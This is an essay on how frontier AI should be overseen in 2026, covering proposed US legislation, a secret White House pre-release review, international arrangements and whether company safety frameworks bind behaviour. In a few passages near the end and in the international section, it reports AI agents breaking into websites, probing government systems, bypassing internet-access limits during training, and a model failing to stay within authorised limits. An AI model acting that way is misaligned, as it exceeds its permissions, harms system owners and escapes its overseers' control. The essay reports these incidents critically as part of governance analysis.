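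A clinical trial measures a drug's effect on patients with a particular illness at a particular dose. A general-purpose model has no single use, and people who want to make weapons with it won't enrol in a trial. Trials also take years, whereas AI companies release new models within weeks or months of each other. Semafor adds that safety evaluations rely on knowledge from past mistakes, and compares today's models to aeroplanes in the 1920s, before decades of regulation and research made flying safe.

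A supporter of regulation can accept all of this. The FDA decides whether the evidence for a drug is good enough, and the seller has the burden of proof. It doesn't certify that the drug is harmless, either. The comparison is a good argument for having an outsider judge the evidence, but it gives legislators little help in choosing the tests.

Waiting for AI to cause harm before regulating it is also a poor plan, because that harm could be a pandemic. The Los Angeles Times columnist observes that governments have nearly always regulated technologies only after the damage was plain. Doctors identified black lung in coal miners in the mid-19th century, but federal oversight of coal dust began only in 1969.

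### What binding law would contain

David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw its safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He resigned in autumn 2026 after three and a half years at the company. He told the Associated Press that the voluntary White House Accord was "no substitute for hard law". In an essay for The Atlantic, he called for safeguards like those in nuclear power and aviation, where several layers of planning and oversight limit the effects of human error.

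Robinson doesn't think a law would be enough, though. Business Today's *‘Not nearly careful enough’* quotes him as saying "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws", because he mainly blames the culture of companies that sprint from one launch to the next. OpenAI rejects his description and says it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. His experience makes him a good witness to how a safety framework works under commercial pressure, but he was describing one company.

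On September 16, twenty organisations made the case for legislation to the Senate in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports and Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Alexander Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, also signed. They mainly wanted the government to set mandatory safety standards, independent auditors to examine models with or without the developer's consent, and states to remain free to go further than Congress. They also wanted more examination of models before developers use them internally, because a review before public release would not cover that use.

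Legislators have proposed several forms of stronger public control. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a plan under which NIST would write the standards and independent auditors would check that developers met them before release (MeriTalk, *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). Senate negotiators were discussing a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). But their draft would also have overridden state AI laws, which the 20 organisations opposed unless states could add to the federal rules.

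Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest. Their bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, pause the most advanced AI development until the department had written safety rules, and then require federal approval before deployment. It would also permanently ban superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations. Boston 25 News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that employees at OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill but that it was unlikely to pass Congress.

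These plans would make the standard-setter independent of the companies, but not necessarily of the president. NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary ordered the restrictions on Fable 5, and a president would choose the head of a new department. A commission whose members served fixed terms would probably be further from daily politics, although a president would still appoint them. A regulator created to address companies' conflicts of interest would also need safeguards to stop the White House from using it against a company it disliked.

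### Oversight designed with the industry

In May, officials were considering a working group of technology executives and government staff to design the review of new models. Hatheway objected at the time that companies shouldn't help design a review of their own products, and that a review with no consequences isn't meaningful oversight. If officials find a serious danger but can't act on it, the developer still decides what to do.

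Graham Steele, a former assistant Treasury secretary, later criticized the Accord, warning that companies can pressure internal evaluation teams and the outsiders they hire. He also asked whether AI companies should have the power to make decisions with such broad social and political effects. When the Associated Press asked how the administration would monitor compliance, the White House did not answer directly.

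Evaluators' dependence on companies is a practical problem as well as a matter of principle. One person quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) said that developers give evaluators access voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". The same person attributed short testing windows and limited access to this arrangement. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may get less time with the next model.

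The Los Angeles Times columnist fears that CAISI could become a "cat's paw" of the industry, since nearly every AI company belongs to a NIST consortium on AI standards. This is weak evidence of capture, because most academic research institutions also belong. He offers better evidence in a historical example. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency tycoon, asked Congress to have the Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulate his industry. The columnist says Bankman-Fried chose the commission because it was underfunded and overworked, while the alternative regulator was well funded and sceptical of cryptocurrency. OpenAI's support for CAISI differs somewhat, because OpenAI has asked Congress to give the agency more money and staff.

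A regulator still has to work with the industry, because most of the knowledge is there. Hatheway reports that the private sector holds nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to work there. Officials who never talked to developers would probably write bad tests. The FDA depends on fees from drug companies for much of its drug-review budget, but it can still refuse to approve their drugs.

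Hatheway would build expertise outside the industry, in a network of university and nonprofit institutes with their own computers and funding from government and philanthropy. The institutes would repeat the companies' tests and publish the results. Having several institutes would help prevent regulatory capture, because no single one could declare a developer's models safe on its own. Building the network would take years, and the institutes would still need a law that gave them access to unreleased models.

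### Harms that a threshold leaves out

Several proposals would let the government stop a model only if it threatened an enormous disaster. Truthout criticises Anthropic's draft bill for its narrow conditions, and the FRONTIER Act has a similar limit. The act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

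Critics object that these bills require the government to show that disaster is close, whereas the medicines model requires the seller to show that its product is safe enough. Their second complaint concerns harms that come one at a time. A chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice to 200 people in separate conversations could injure more people than Anthropic's threshold requires, but not in a single disaster. A drug regulator would add those cases together. Hatheway also wants evaluators to look at privacy and the reliability of information, which the catastrophic-risk bills ignore.

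Companies can fairly answer the second complaint by saying that a ban is a severe remedy, and that officials who could impose one over privacy or misinformation could easily abuse it. Other laws can deal with smaller harms through fines and damages. The 20 organisations seem to partly accept this division, since their letter mentions extra rules on children's chatbots as a separate matter for Congress. But this answer doesn't address the complaint about proof, because even a law limited to catastrophes could require developers to show that their safeguards work.

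### The case for letting officials decide

The national-security case starts from how quickly the danger can change. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* reports that in the first month of testing with Anthropic's first Mythos model, Mozilla used it to fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. Across about 50 partners, the model found more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown flaws.

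Suppose a developer finishes a model that can break into the control systems of water plants. A regulator that follows last year's rule might test for the wrong thing, and a new rule could take months. An official with broad discretion could call the developer the same afternoon, delay the release and warn the plants. The June executive order also takes account of changing capabilities. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that agencies must maintain the hacking benchmark as well as develop it, presumably because the most advanced models keep changing, and contrasts the benchmark with the EU's published criteria.

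Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, says in MeriTalk's *Cairncross* that AI is putting attacks that once required a sophisticated state within reach of many more people. But he opposes a uniform "top-down regulatory regime" because it could slow innovation. He argues mainly for flexibility and fast deployment, and much less for keeping models off the market.

Officials may also know things that nobody else can know. What an AI evaluation can do depends partly on whom it is meant to protect against, and *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that the greatest capabilities of hostile states are classified. If an evaluator discovers that a model can disrupt satellite links, how much that matters depends on whether an enemy can already do it. An intelligence agency might know the answer but be unable to publish it without revealing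 a source.

There is also a good reason to keep the tests secret. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) criticizes the order but accepts that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. The government also wants to use what it learns. In *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, by Brookie, deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues, Tess deBlanc-Knowles considers it a significant strategic advantage for officials to strengthen government systems before a new model comes out. Semafor makes the same point about offensive hacking, which no government would want to describe in public.

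Some advocates want officials to see much more than they do now. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, would require developers to disclose any system that reached a certain level on the classified benchmark, whatever its stage of development. The 20 organisations also want scrutiny of models that companies use internally, so both think that waiting for a finished product is too late.

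### How much secrecy the argument supports

These arguments justify temporary emergency powers and keeping intelligence and test questions secret, but they don't justify keeping the procedure or its legal basis secret. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* gives a useful precedent from export controls. For decades, the government published thresholds such as encryption key length, so that companies knew when the rules applied to them, but kept its assessment methods classified.

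The executive order classified the benchmark and the threshold for covered models but not the voluntary framework for reviewing those models, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House still kept the framework private. A spokesperson quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* said the administration wouldn't share material with the public merely because it was unclassified.

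The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on September 1 to obtain the administration's AI testing framework, the names of participating companies and the legal basis for the review. On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that an administration that has retaliated against AI companies shouldn't be able to choose in secret which models come out and who gets them.

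Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list of what it withheld. Officials withheld the seven-page framework itself, claiming that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and citing confidential deliberations. Another 28 records are messages to AI companies specifying which partners could have early access to a model. Those messages draw on confidential customer lists, so the government has a plausible reason to protect names. It cited a draft executive order from May as the legal basis, but withheld that too. A court may still order the release of some records, but outsiders can't currently tell whether the framework's procedures contain dangerous secrets.

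Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark exaggerates the danger of one kind of model, no outside researcher can rerun it. Hickok adds that many security professionals at critical infrastructure companies won't know the criteria, although the review is meant to help protect their systems. She also notes that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress.

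The Cato Institute (2026) accepts that some details must stay classified but warns that people may attribute approvals to cronyism and refusals to politics. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies also benefit because they have read the rules and most open-source developers have not. That advantage matters less while the framework exempts open-weight models. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) defends the exemption on the grounds that open and closed models have different life cycles. But the exempt models are the hardest to withdraw after release.

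Opposition to this secrecy crosses the usual political lines. Public Citizen and the free-market R Street Institute both signed ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). In August, five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner and Mark Kelly, proposed a compromise in which the administration would publish the framework and answer their questions in an unclassified document, with a classified annex if necessary (Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026)).

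### Where the two views conflict

A regulator and a security agency could disagree about the same models. Suppose one model is very good at finding flaws in banking software and has strong safeguards, while another is mediocre at hacking but will help almost anyone make a biological virus. Security officials might hold back the first for a month while they patched government systems, and might never examine the second, because the current benchmark measures only hacking. A regulator with a broader remit would block the second until the developer fixed its safeguards. But it might approve the first at once because that model met the published standard, leaving the government no time to prepare.

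A security agency also has its own interests. The NSA protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, so it may want a model's hacking abilities for itself. An independent regulator would have no such use for the model it was judging. Hatheway thinks a review staffed by intelligence officials and directly influenced by the big technology companies would be no better than relying on a few chief executives. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the Fable directive as part of a shift that takes the question of who may use these models out of open politics. Steele's question about whether AI companies should have so much power applies equally to a few officials whose reasons the public can't read.

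But a regulator that insisted on published evidence could be unable to act if the only evidence of an attack came from a spy. War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, has published a proposal for a review agency that Congress would create. The government would carry the burden of proof, and no restriction could continue without a written decision and an independently validated finding. If officials missed a deadline, the restriction would lapse. Security officials could no longer restrict a model indefinitely on their own word, and advocates of open regulation would have to accept that someone with a security clearance might check evidence the advocates could never see.

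## The case for international oversight

Advocates of international oversight want several states to share some of the rules, tests or inspections for AI models. An American regulator or security agency would work for the United States, but people in other countries use the same models and run many of the same risks.

### Harm and dependence across borders

OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Australia had no authority over how the company tested or contained them. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche on a more dangerous version of this accident. If AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, he writes, it is unclear how either government could assure the other that the intrusion wasn't a deliberate attack.

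US government vetting also can't keep Chinese models off the world market. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) cite an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help making bioweapons less reliably than American models did. They add that a cyberattack that shut down much of Chinese manufacturing could harm the world about as much as the COVID pandemic did. Each country therefore has a selfish reason to care about the other's safeguards.

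A national review mainly protects the nation that runs it. Suppose a model can break into a control system that power companies use in both Ohio and Kerala. Under the June executive order, the Ohio company might become a trusted partner and fix the flaw in March. The Kerala company might not learn of the flaw until the model comes out in April, when attackers might learn of it too.

Foreign users can also lose a model overnight, as they did in June when the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *On Fable and Export Controls*, by the security research community AI Village, objects that many of the volunteers who maintain open-source software aren't American. These volunteers use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them, in software that Americans also run. AI Village doesn't identify an attack that succeeded because of the shutdown, and Fable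 5 was back in under three weeks. But a foreign company that relies on an American model has no vote in the US and has to plan for a longer interruption.

Most countries can't solve this by building their own models. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at about 5%. For many foreign users, the easiest alternative to American models is an open-weight Chinese one, so abrupt American restrictions may push them towards models that American officials can't control.

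An international agreement probably couldn't force the United States to keep supplying a model it considered dangerous. It could more plausibly secure advance notice, an explanation to allied governments and a transition period for hospitals and other essential services.

### Why states hesitate to slow down alone

A developer that holds back a model may lose customers to a rival, and a government that makes all its developers wait may fear falling behind another country. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models this as a race between two players. Depending on the size of the prize and the harm from losing control, both may pause, both may race, or the leader may pause while the other tries to catch up. In a fourth case, both would rather pause, but neither trusts the other to do it.

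A simple example shows why trust matters. Suppose each of two states values a joint slowdown at 60 and a joint race at 30. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and its rival gets 50, because the rival takes the lead but runs a greater risk of disaster. Each state does best by slowing down if it is sure the other will too, but it does better by racing if it puts the chance of that below 75%.

Suppose both governments believe that the winner takes nearly everything, so that racing alone is worth 80. Each then prefers to race whatever the other does. Inspectors could change this by catching a cheating government early. If the other side then resumed racing, the cheating government might end up with 35 instead of 80, and both would do better by keeping the agreement.

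Governments may lose less by acting alone than they fear. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that slowing American companies would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. It says the United States could begin with its own rules and then seek international coordination. This approach works better for a country with a comfortable lead than for one in second or third place.

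### What the existing bodies can do

None of the main international arrangements can order a company to change or withdraw a model. The EU can, but only for its own market.

| | Request information | Inspect models | Publish | Compel | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | No body has this task | No | Companies publish their own frameworks | No | Still voluntary, with no common thresholds |
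| G7 Hiroshima framework, run by the OECD | Yes, by voluntary questionnaire | No | Yes, the companies' answers | No | A standing scheme; the first 20 answers came out in 2025 |
| Network of national AI institutes | Only through its members' own agreements | Members can test together | Yes, joint methods and findings | No | Coordinated by the UK, without China |
| UN scientific panel | It can invite evidence | No | Yes, a yearly report | No | Established, with 40 members |
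| UN Global Dialogue | No | No | Summaries of its discussions | No | A yearly meeting, next planned for New York in 2027 |
| US and China dialogue | Each government can ask the other | No | Whatever the governments choose | No | Agreed in September; channel still under construction in November |

The Seoul commitments are the closest of these to the companies' own standards. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records promises that companies first made on May 21, 2024. The UK government announced that day that the first 16 companies included Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Longterm Wiki later counted 20 organisations. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. Each also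 promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the model's risk below those thresholds.

That last promise is strong, but the company sets the threshold and decides whether it has been crossed. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the pledge but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany it, according to Tech Monitor. Governments said at Seoul that they would work on proposals for common thresholds before the French summit. They didn't agree on any at that summit, and the Korea Times column reports that nine of the twelve leading companies now set thresholds but have no common benchmark.

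The G7, a group of seven large democracies, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023 through the Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, turned the code into a questionnaire in February 2025. Companies use it to report how they identify risks, secure their models, handle incidents and label AI-generated content, among other things. The OECD publishes the answers side by side, so readers can easily see when one company uses outside testers and another doesn't mention any. But the OECD doesn't check whether the answers are true, and a company that gives a vague answer faces no penalty.

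The national institutes can do more because they have technical staff. Ten founding members, including the United States, the UK, Japan, Kenya and the EU, first met as a network in San Francisco in November 2024. They have run joint tests to see whether laboratories in different countries get similar results from the same model. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from the network's name, which now refers to measurement, evaluation and science. Members such as CAISI and the British institute can examine unreleased models when developers give them access, but Kenya doesn't get the same access through its membership.

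The UN General Assembly created its two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews the evidence but must not prescribe policy, much like the UN's climate panel. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives all member states, including those with no large developer and no seat in the G7, a place to discuss AI. The resolution scheduled the Dialogue's first meeting for July 2026 in Geneva. Neither body can require a company to hand over a model or a document. The panel could still help a small government that has to judge a developer's claim about biological risk but has no staff with the expertise to do so.

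### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, mainly about military uses. That November they agreed that decisions about nuclear weapons should not be delegated to AI. The September 2026 summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). The governments did announce a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows their published accounts side by side. The two are nearly the same, except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI".

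In a November speech covered in Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), Treasury Secretary Bessent said the channel between the US and China would let each country quickly notify the other about serious incidents with its models. He also expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing models before release. Trump and Xi were due to discuss the channel again at the Asia-Pacific summit on November 18 and 19.

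This is more than a promise to talk, but its usefulness depends on the details. Stephen Wu, an investor who follows the talks, told the news agency AFP that the main questions are what counts as an incident and who sits at each end. If American agents broke into a Chinese power company at night, a call within an hour might prevent retaliation, but waiting two days for legal review might make the call too late.

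### Proposals for a stronger system

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes three steps to slow the improvement of AI models. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators lasting access to its work, similar to what its own employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where antitrust law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China.

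According to the New Indian Express column, the plan for China has four levels, ranging from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The third is a SALT-style "speed limit" on AI systems that build better AI systems. Pielemeier and colleagues say Anthropic's proposals also include a global standards body that could pause or slow releases. At this stage, each government would need evaluators to tell it whether the other's companies were keeping the agreement. Beijing would need a reason to trust evaluators in California, and Chinese laboratories would have to let in evaluators whom Washington trusted.

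Amodei doesn't want cooperation at the expense of the American lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) welcomed the incident channel but said that the United States should keep its export controls, and he called a full stop to AI development both infeasible and undesirable. The New Indian Express columnist sees a tension here, writing that in the Leuven model the country behind stops racing when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, and that cutting its chip supply doesn't have that effect. If the model is right, sharing incident data with China might achieve more than Amodei's essay suggests. But the model leaves out a good deal, including the possibility that a country with fewer chips can't catch up.

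Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on September 23, 2026, and the Associated Press reported that the heads of AI firms warned of a risk to all. OpenAI's clearest published idea for an international body dates from May 2023, when Altman and two colleagues wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. This body could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment, but only for projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. They wanted individual countries to decide questions such as what an AI may say.

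Other proposals put less power in one place. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposes that each country regulate its own companies and let every other country verify what they are doing, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The agreement would begin with the United States and China. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants the two governments to use their dialogue to write joint guidelines on automated AI research and prepare ways to verify compliance, with national AI institutes building the technical tools. More than 1,300 employees of frontier developers had asked the US government in July to prepare for this kind of coordination.

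Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international body certify countries instead of companies. Each state would license its own developers under agreed minimum standards, and the body would check each state's licensing. Members would restrict AI-related trade with states that failed certification. This would give countries a commercial reason to join, and the body wouldn't need to examine every model.

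Mutual recognition of tests would require even less. Suppose the British institute tests a model's ability to help make a virus and Japan accepts the result. The developer avoids a second test, and the few biologists Japan has for this work can test something else. Aviation authorities already rely on each other's checks, but the Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of doing so. After two had crashed, China and the EU grounded the planes before the United States did, and the European regulator later did its own checks before letting them fly again. A state that accepts foreign tests should therefore keep enough expertise to notice when those tests have failed.

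### Objections and replies

Many governments would refuse to let foreigners decide which models their citizens may use. Kokotajlo's plan partly addresses this concern about sovereignty because it has no global regulator. But he would let each side shut down some of the other's computing power if the deal collapsed, using remote switches or data centres built in third countries. That seems a much greater loss of sovereignty than inspection, and the Pentagon and the Chinese army seem very unlikely to accept it.

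Verification is the hardest technical problem. The New Indian Express column points out that SALT limited missiles, which satellites could count, and that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because states couldn't detect them from a distance. From outside, a data centre that trains a new model looks like one that answers users' questions. Kokotajlo replies that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that states could declare. Declarations would help inspectors find the machines, but to determine what the machines were doing, inspectors would also need meters on the chips, access to records or people inside the company.

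The papers in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) similarly conclude that traditional arms control suits advanced AI badly. States could follow the example of the 1963 treaty, which banned what they could check and left the rest for later. For AI, they could begin by declaring large data centres and reporting incidents that a victim would notice anyway.

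Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for the United States now than it was in 2024. An administration that won't publish its review framework is unlikely to show foreign inspectors a classified hacking test. China would presumably be just as reluctant. Governments could still share how they run a test without sharing the questions, or warn each other about a flaw without explaining how they found it. Even a warning carries some risk, because a government warned about a flaw in a power grid also learns where to attack.

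Large negotiations are also slow. The first Global Dialogue was planned for eleven months after the UN resolution, and frontier developers release several models in that time. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that global policymakers were struggling to agree on how to respond to Amodei's essay. The Straits Times quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as calling an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Small agreements can move faster, as the incident channel did, and a few governments could start mutual recognition without waiting for the rest.

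Setting up oversight quickly among a small group disadvantages everyone left out. The New Indian Express column observes that every measure for slowing China would also slow India. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* objects that companies would have too much influence over the oversight bodies that Hassabis and Amodei propose. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* therefore calls for a UN process on verification and a body with wider legitimacy that could certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. Under this proposal, the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks would have a central role in setting the standards.

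That would be fairer, but the United States and China together hold about 90% of AI computing capacity, according to Korea Times figures. An oversight body they refused to join could apply even good standards to very little. If the two countries alone controlled it, its standards could apply widely, but it might ignore everybody else. The least bad option may be for the two powers to agree on incident reports and inspections first, as long as other states get the results and a say in the standards.

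### Company standards as a shared record

Governments that don't trust each other can still read the same published safety documents. Officials in Nairobi and Beijing can read a safety framework or system card the day a developer in San Francisco releases it. They can see which dangers the developer tested for, rerun some public benchmarks and ask the developer about gaps. A public incident report would also give two governments talking over a hotline a shared account of the incident that neither of them wrote.

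The published record is much weaker on what governments most need to know. Suppose one developer treats a model as dangerous when it helps a novice make a known weapon, while a second does so only when the model can replace an expert. Both might report that their models are "below the threshold", although the second model could be far more dangerous. A foreign official would have to compare the underlying tests, which the companies may have redacted. Common definitions and a few shared tests, which the network of institutes could develop, would help that official more than longer system cards.

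Unequal access is harder to fix. Under the Seoul commitments, companies may withhold sensitive details from the public but are asked to share more with trusted parties, including their home governments. Most frontier developers are based in the United States, so American officials may see the full report on a model that Brazil's hospitals use, while Brazilian officials see only a redacted version. Some models for national security customers may have almost no public record, and system cards won't include results from classified tests. An international body could close part of this gap if developers gave its staff the unredacted reports in confidence and their home governments allowed it.

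## Whether published standards change what companies do

The main views first divide over whether published safety frameworks change what companies do. An official who has read every framework may still not know. People who favour self-governance or disclosure laws assume that the frameworks do change behaviour, at least often enough to matter, while people who want a regulator expect a company to drop or bend its rule once the rule becomes expensive. Evidence can partly settle the question.

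The first group would have good evidence if a company delayed a release, added a safeguard or admitted a breach because of a rule it had published. But it is hard to show that the rule was the reason. Suppose a developer's framework requires it to hold back any model that helps a novice make a weapon. A model fails the test, and the developer waits two months. If the model also kept crashing and the government was threatening to ban it, the developer might have waited anyway. The delay would be better evidence if it had cost the company a lot and nobody else had been pressing for it.

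The events of 2025 and 2026 suggest that published standards have contributed to some safeguards and disclosures, but it is hard to find a release that a published rule alone stopped.

### What the scorecards measure

Several groups grade companies on safety or openness. For the July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), staff used public documents and a company survey to collect evidence on nine companies, under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts then graded the companies in each area, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic scored highest with 2.66, where 4.0 is an A, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

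Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is small for a panel of seven reviewers. If three of them had marked Anthropic one whole grade lower in every area, OpenAI would have come first.

On safety frameworks, the best grade was a B-, and five of the nine companies got a D or worse. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek hadn't published a framework. Meta, which had published a more detailed one, rose from sixth place overall to fourth. A company can therefore improve its score by writing a better document, even if it doesn't treat any model differently.

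The reviewers' recommendations are more useful than the grades for judging whether a rule binds anyone. They want OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group. They couldn't tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without executives' agreement. They found no procedure at xAI connecting a crossed threshold to a release decision, so a model could cross one with no consequences.

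*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of a project based at Stanford University, scores developers out of 100 only on how much they disclose about their models, including how they build them and how people use them. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Companies disclosed least about training data and computing power. But Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, notes that the researchers changed the criteria that year. They also added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The 2025 edition covered 13 developers, so if those three had averaged 20, the other ten would have averaged 46, still below the 2024 average. The new companies alone therefore probably don't explain the whole fall, but the new criteria might explain much of the rest.

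Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* also found that the four developers that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the other nine on questions about how they built their models. This may be because business customers ask more questions than consumers do, though four companies are too few to prove it. If that is the reason, commercial interest explains this part of disclosure better than any published promise does.

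Neither index checks whether companies kept their word. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) came closer by examining what the frameworks commit companies to. It graded 12 frameworks on how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It found many of the commitments too vague for a reader to predict what a company would decide, or to establish afterwards whether it had done what it promised. Commitments that can't be checked are unlikely to change a company's behaviour much.

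Such promises have to be made specific before a reviewer can check compliance. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests translating each commitment into specific controls. For example, a promise to protect model weights could become a rule that two people must approve every copy. Staff can follow that rule more easily, and a reviewer can check whether two people approved each copy. However, the company or a firm it hires would normally design the controls before the review, and could choose ones that are easy to pass.

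Few reviews of this kind exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the effectiveness of safety frameworks uncertain because most are recent, little information is public and there are no standard outside audits. It also cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments, which found that companies had kept some much better than others. Individual decisions are therefore more informative than the scores, although outsiders know about few of them. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, before the most revealing decisions.

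### OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest evidence that published standards change what companies do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development for any model whose abilities reach the Critical level, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached that level for hacking, and it paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. It confirmed the rating on September 1, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). It began releasing the model two days later, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities.

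OpenAI acted much as its framework prescribed. It chose the higher rating itself, although a lower one would have drawn less attention and required less work.

But OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and in June the government had forced a rival to withdraw models that were very good at hacking. CAISI could also test Astra and might have discovered an understated rating. California law required OpenAI to follow its own framework, although the maximum fine was small for a company of its size. The restrictions also cost OpenAI less than cancelling the release would have, because most customers never ask a model to attack anything, and OpenAI could still sell them Astra's other capabilities.

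OpenAI's training pauses probably cost it more, but they are less clearly tied to the framework. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in part of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) of its latest models, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach four weeks earlier and raised the possibility of a Critical rating eleven days earlier, so either could have prompted the pause.

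In September OpenAI announced a much broader pause, covering training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models. OpenAI said an agent had got around limits on its internet access during a training run on September 20, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer, which OpenAI had disclosed hours earlier. In both explanations, the pause followed an incident rather than a test result that crossed a published threshold. A company with no framework might also stop work after such an incident, especially if reporters were asking about it.

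OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to reporting summarised in Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Giving up a release is expensive, and OpenAI had promised that month to slow or stop work on systems it couldn't sufficiently safeguard. But an agent that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product. A bank that let one handle customer accounts could lose money and sue. OpenAI had both a safety promise and a commercial reason to hold the model back, so the decision is weak evidence about what it would do if the two conflicted.

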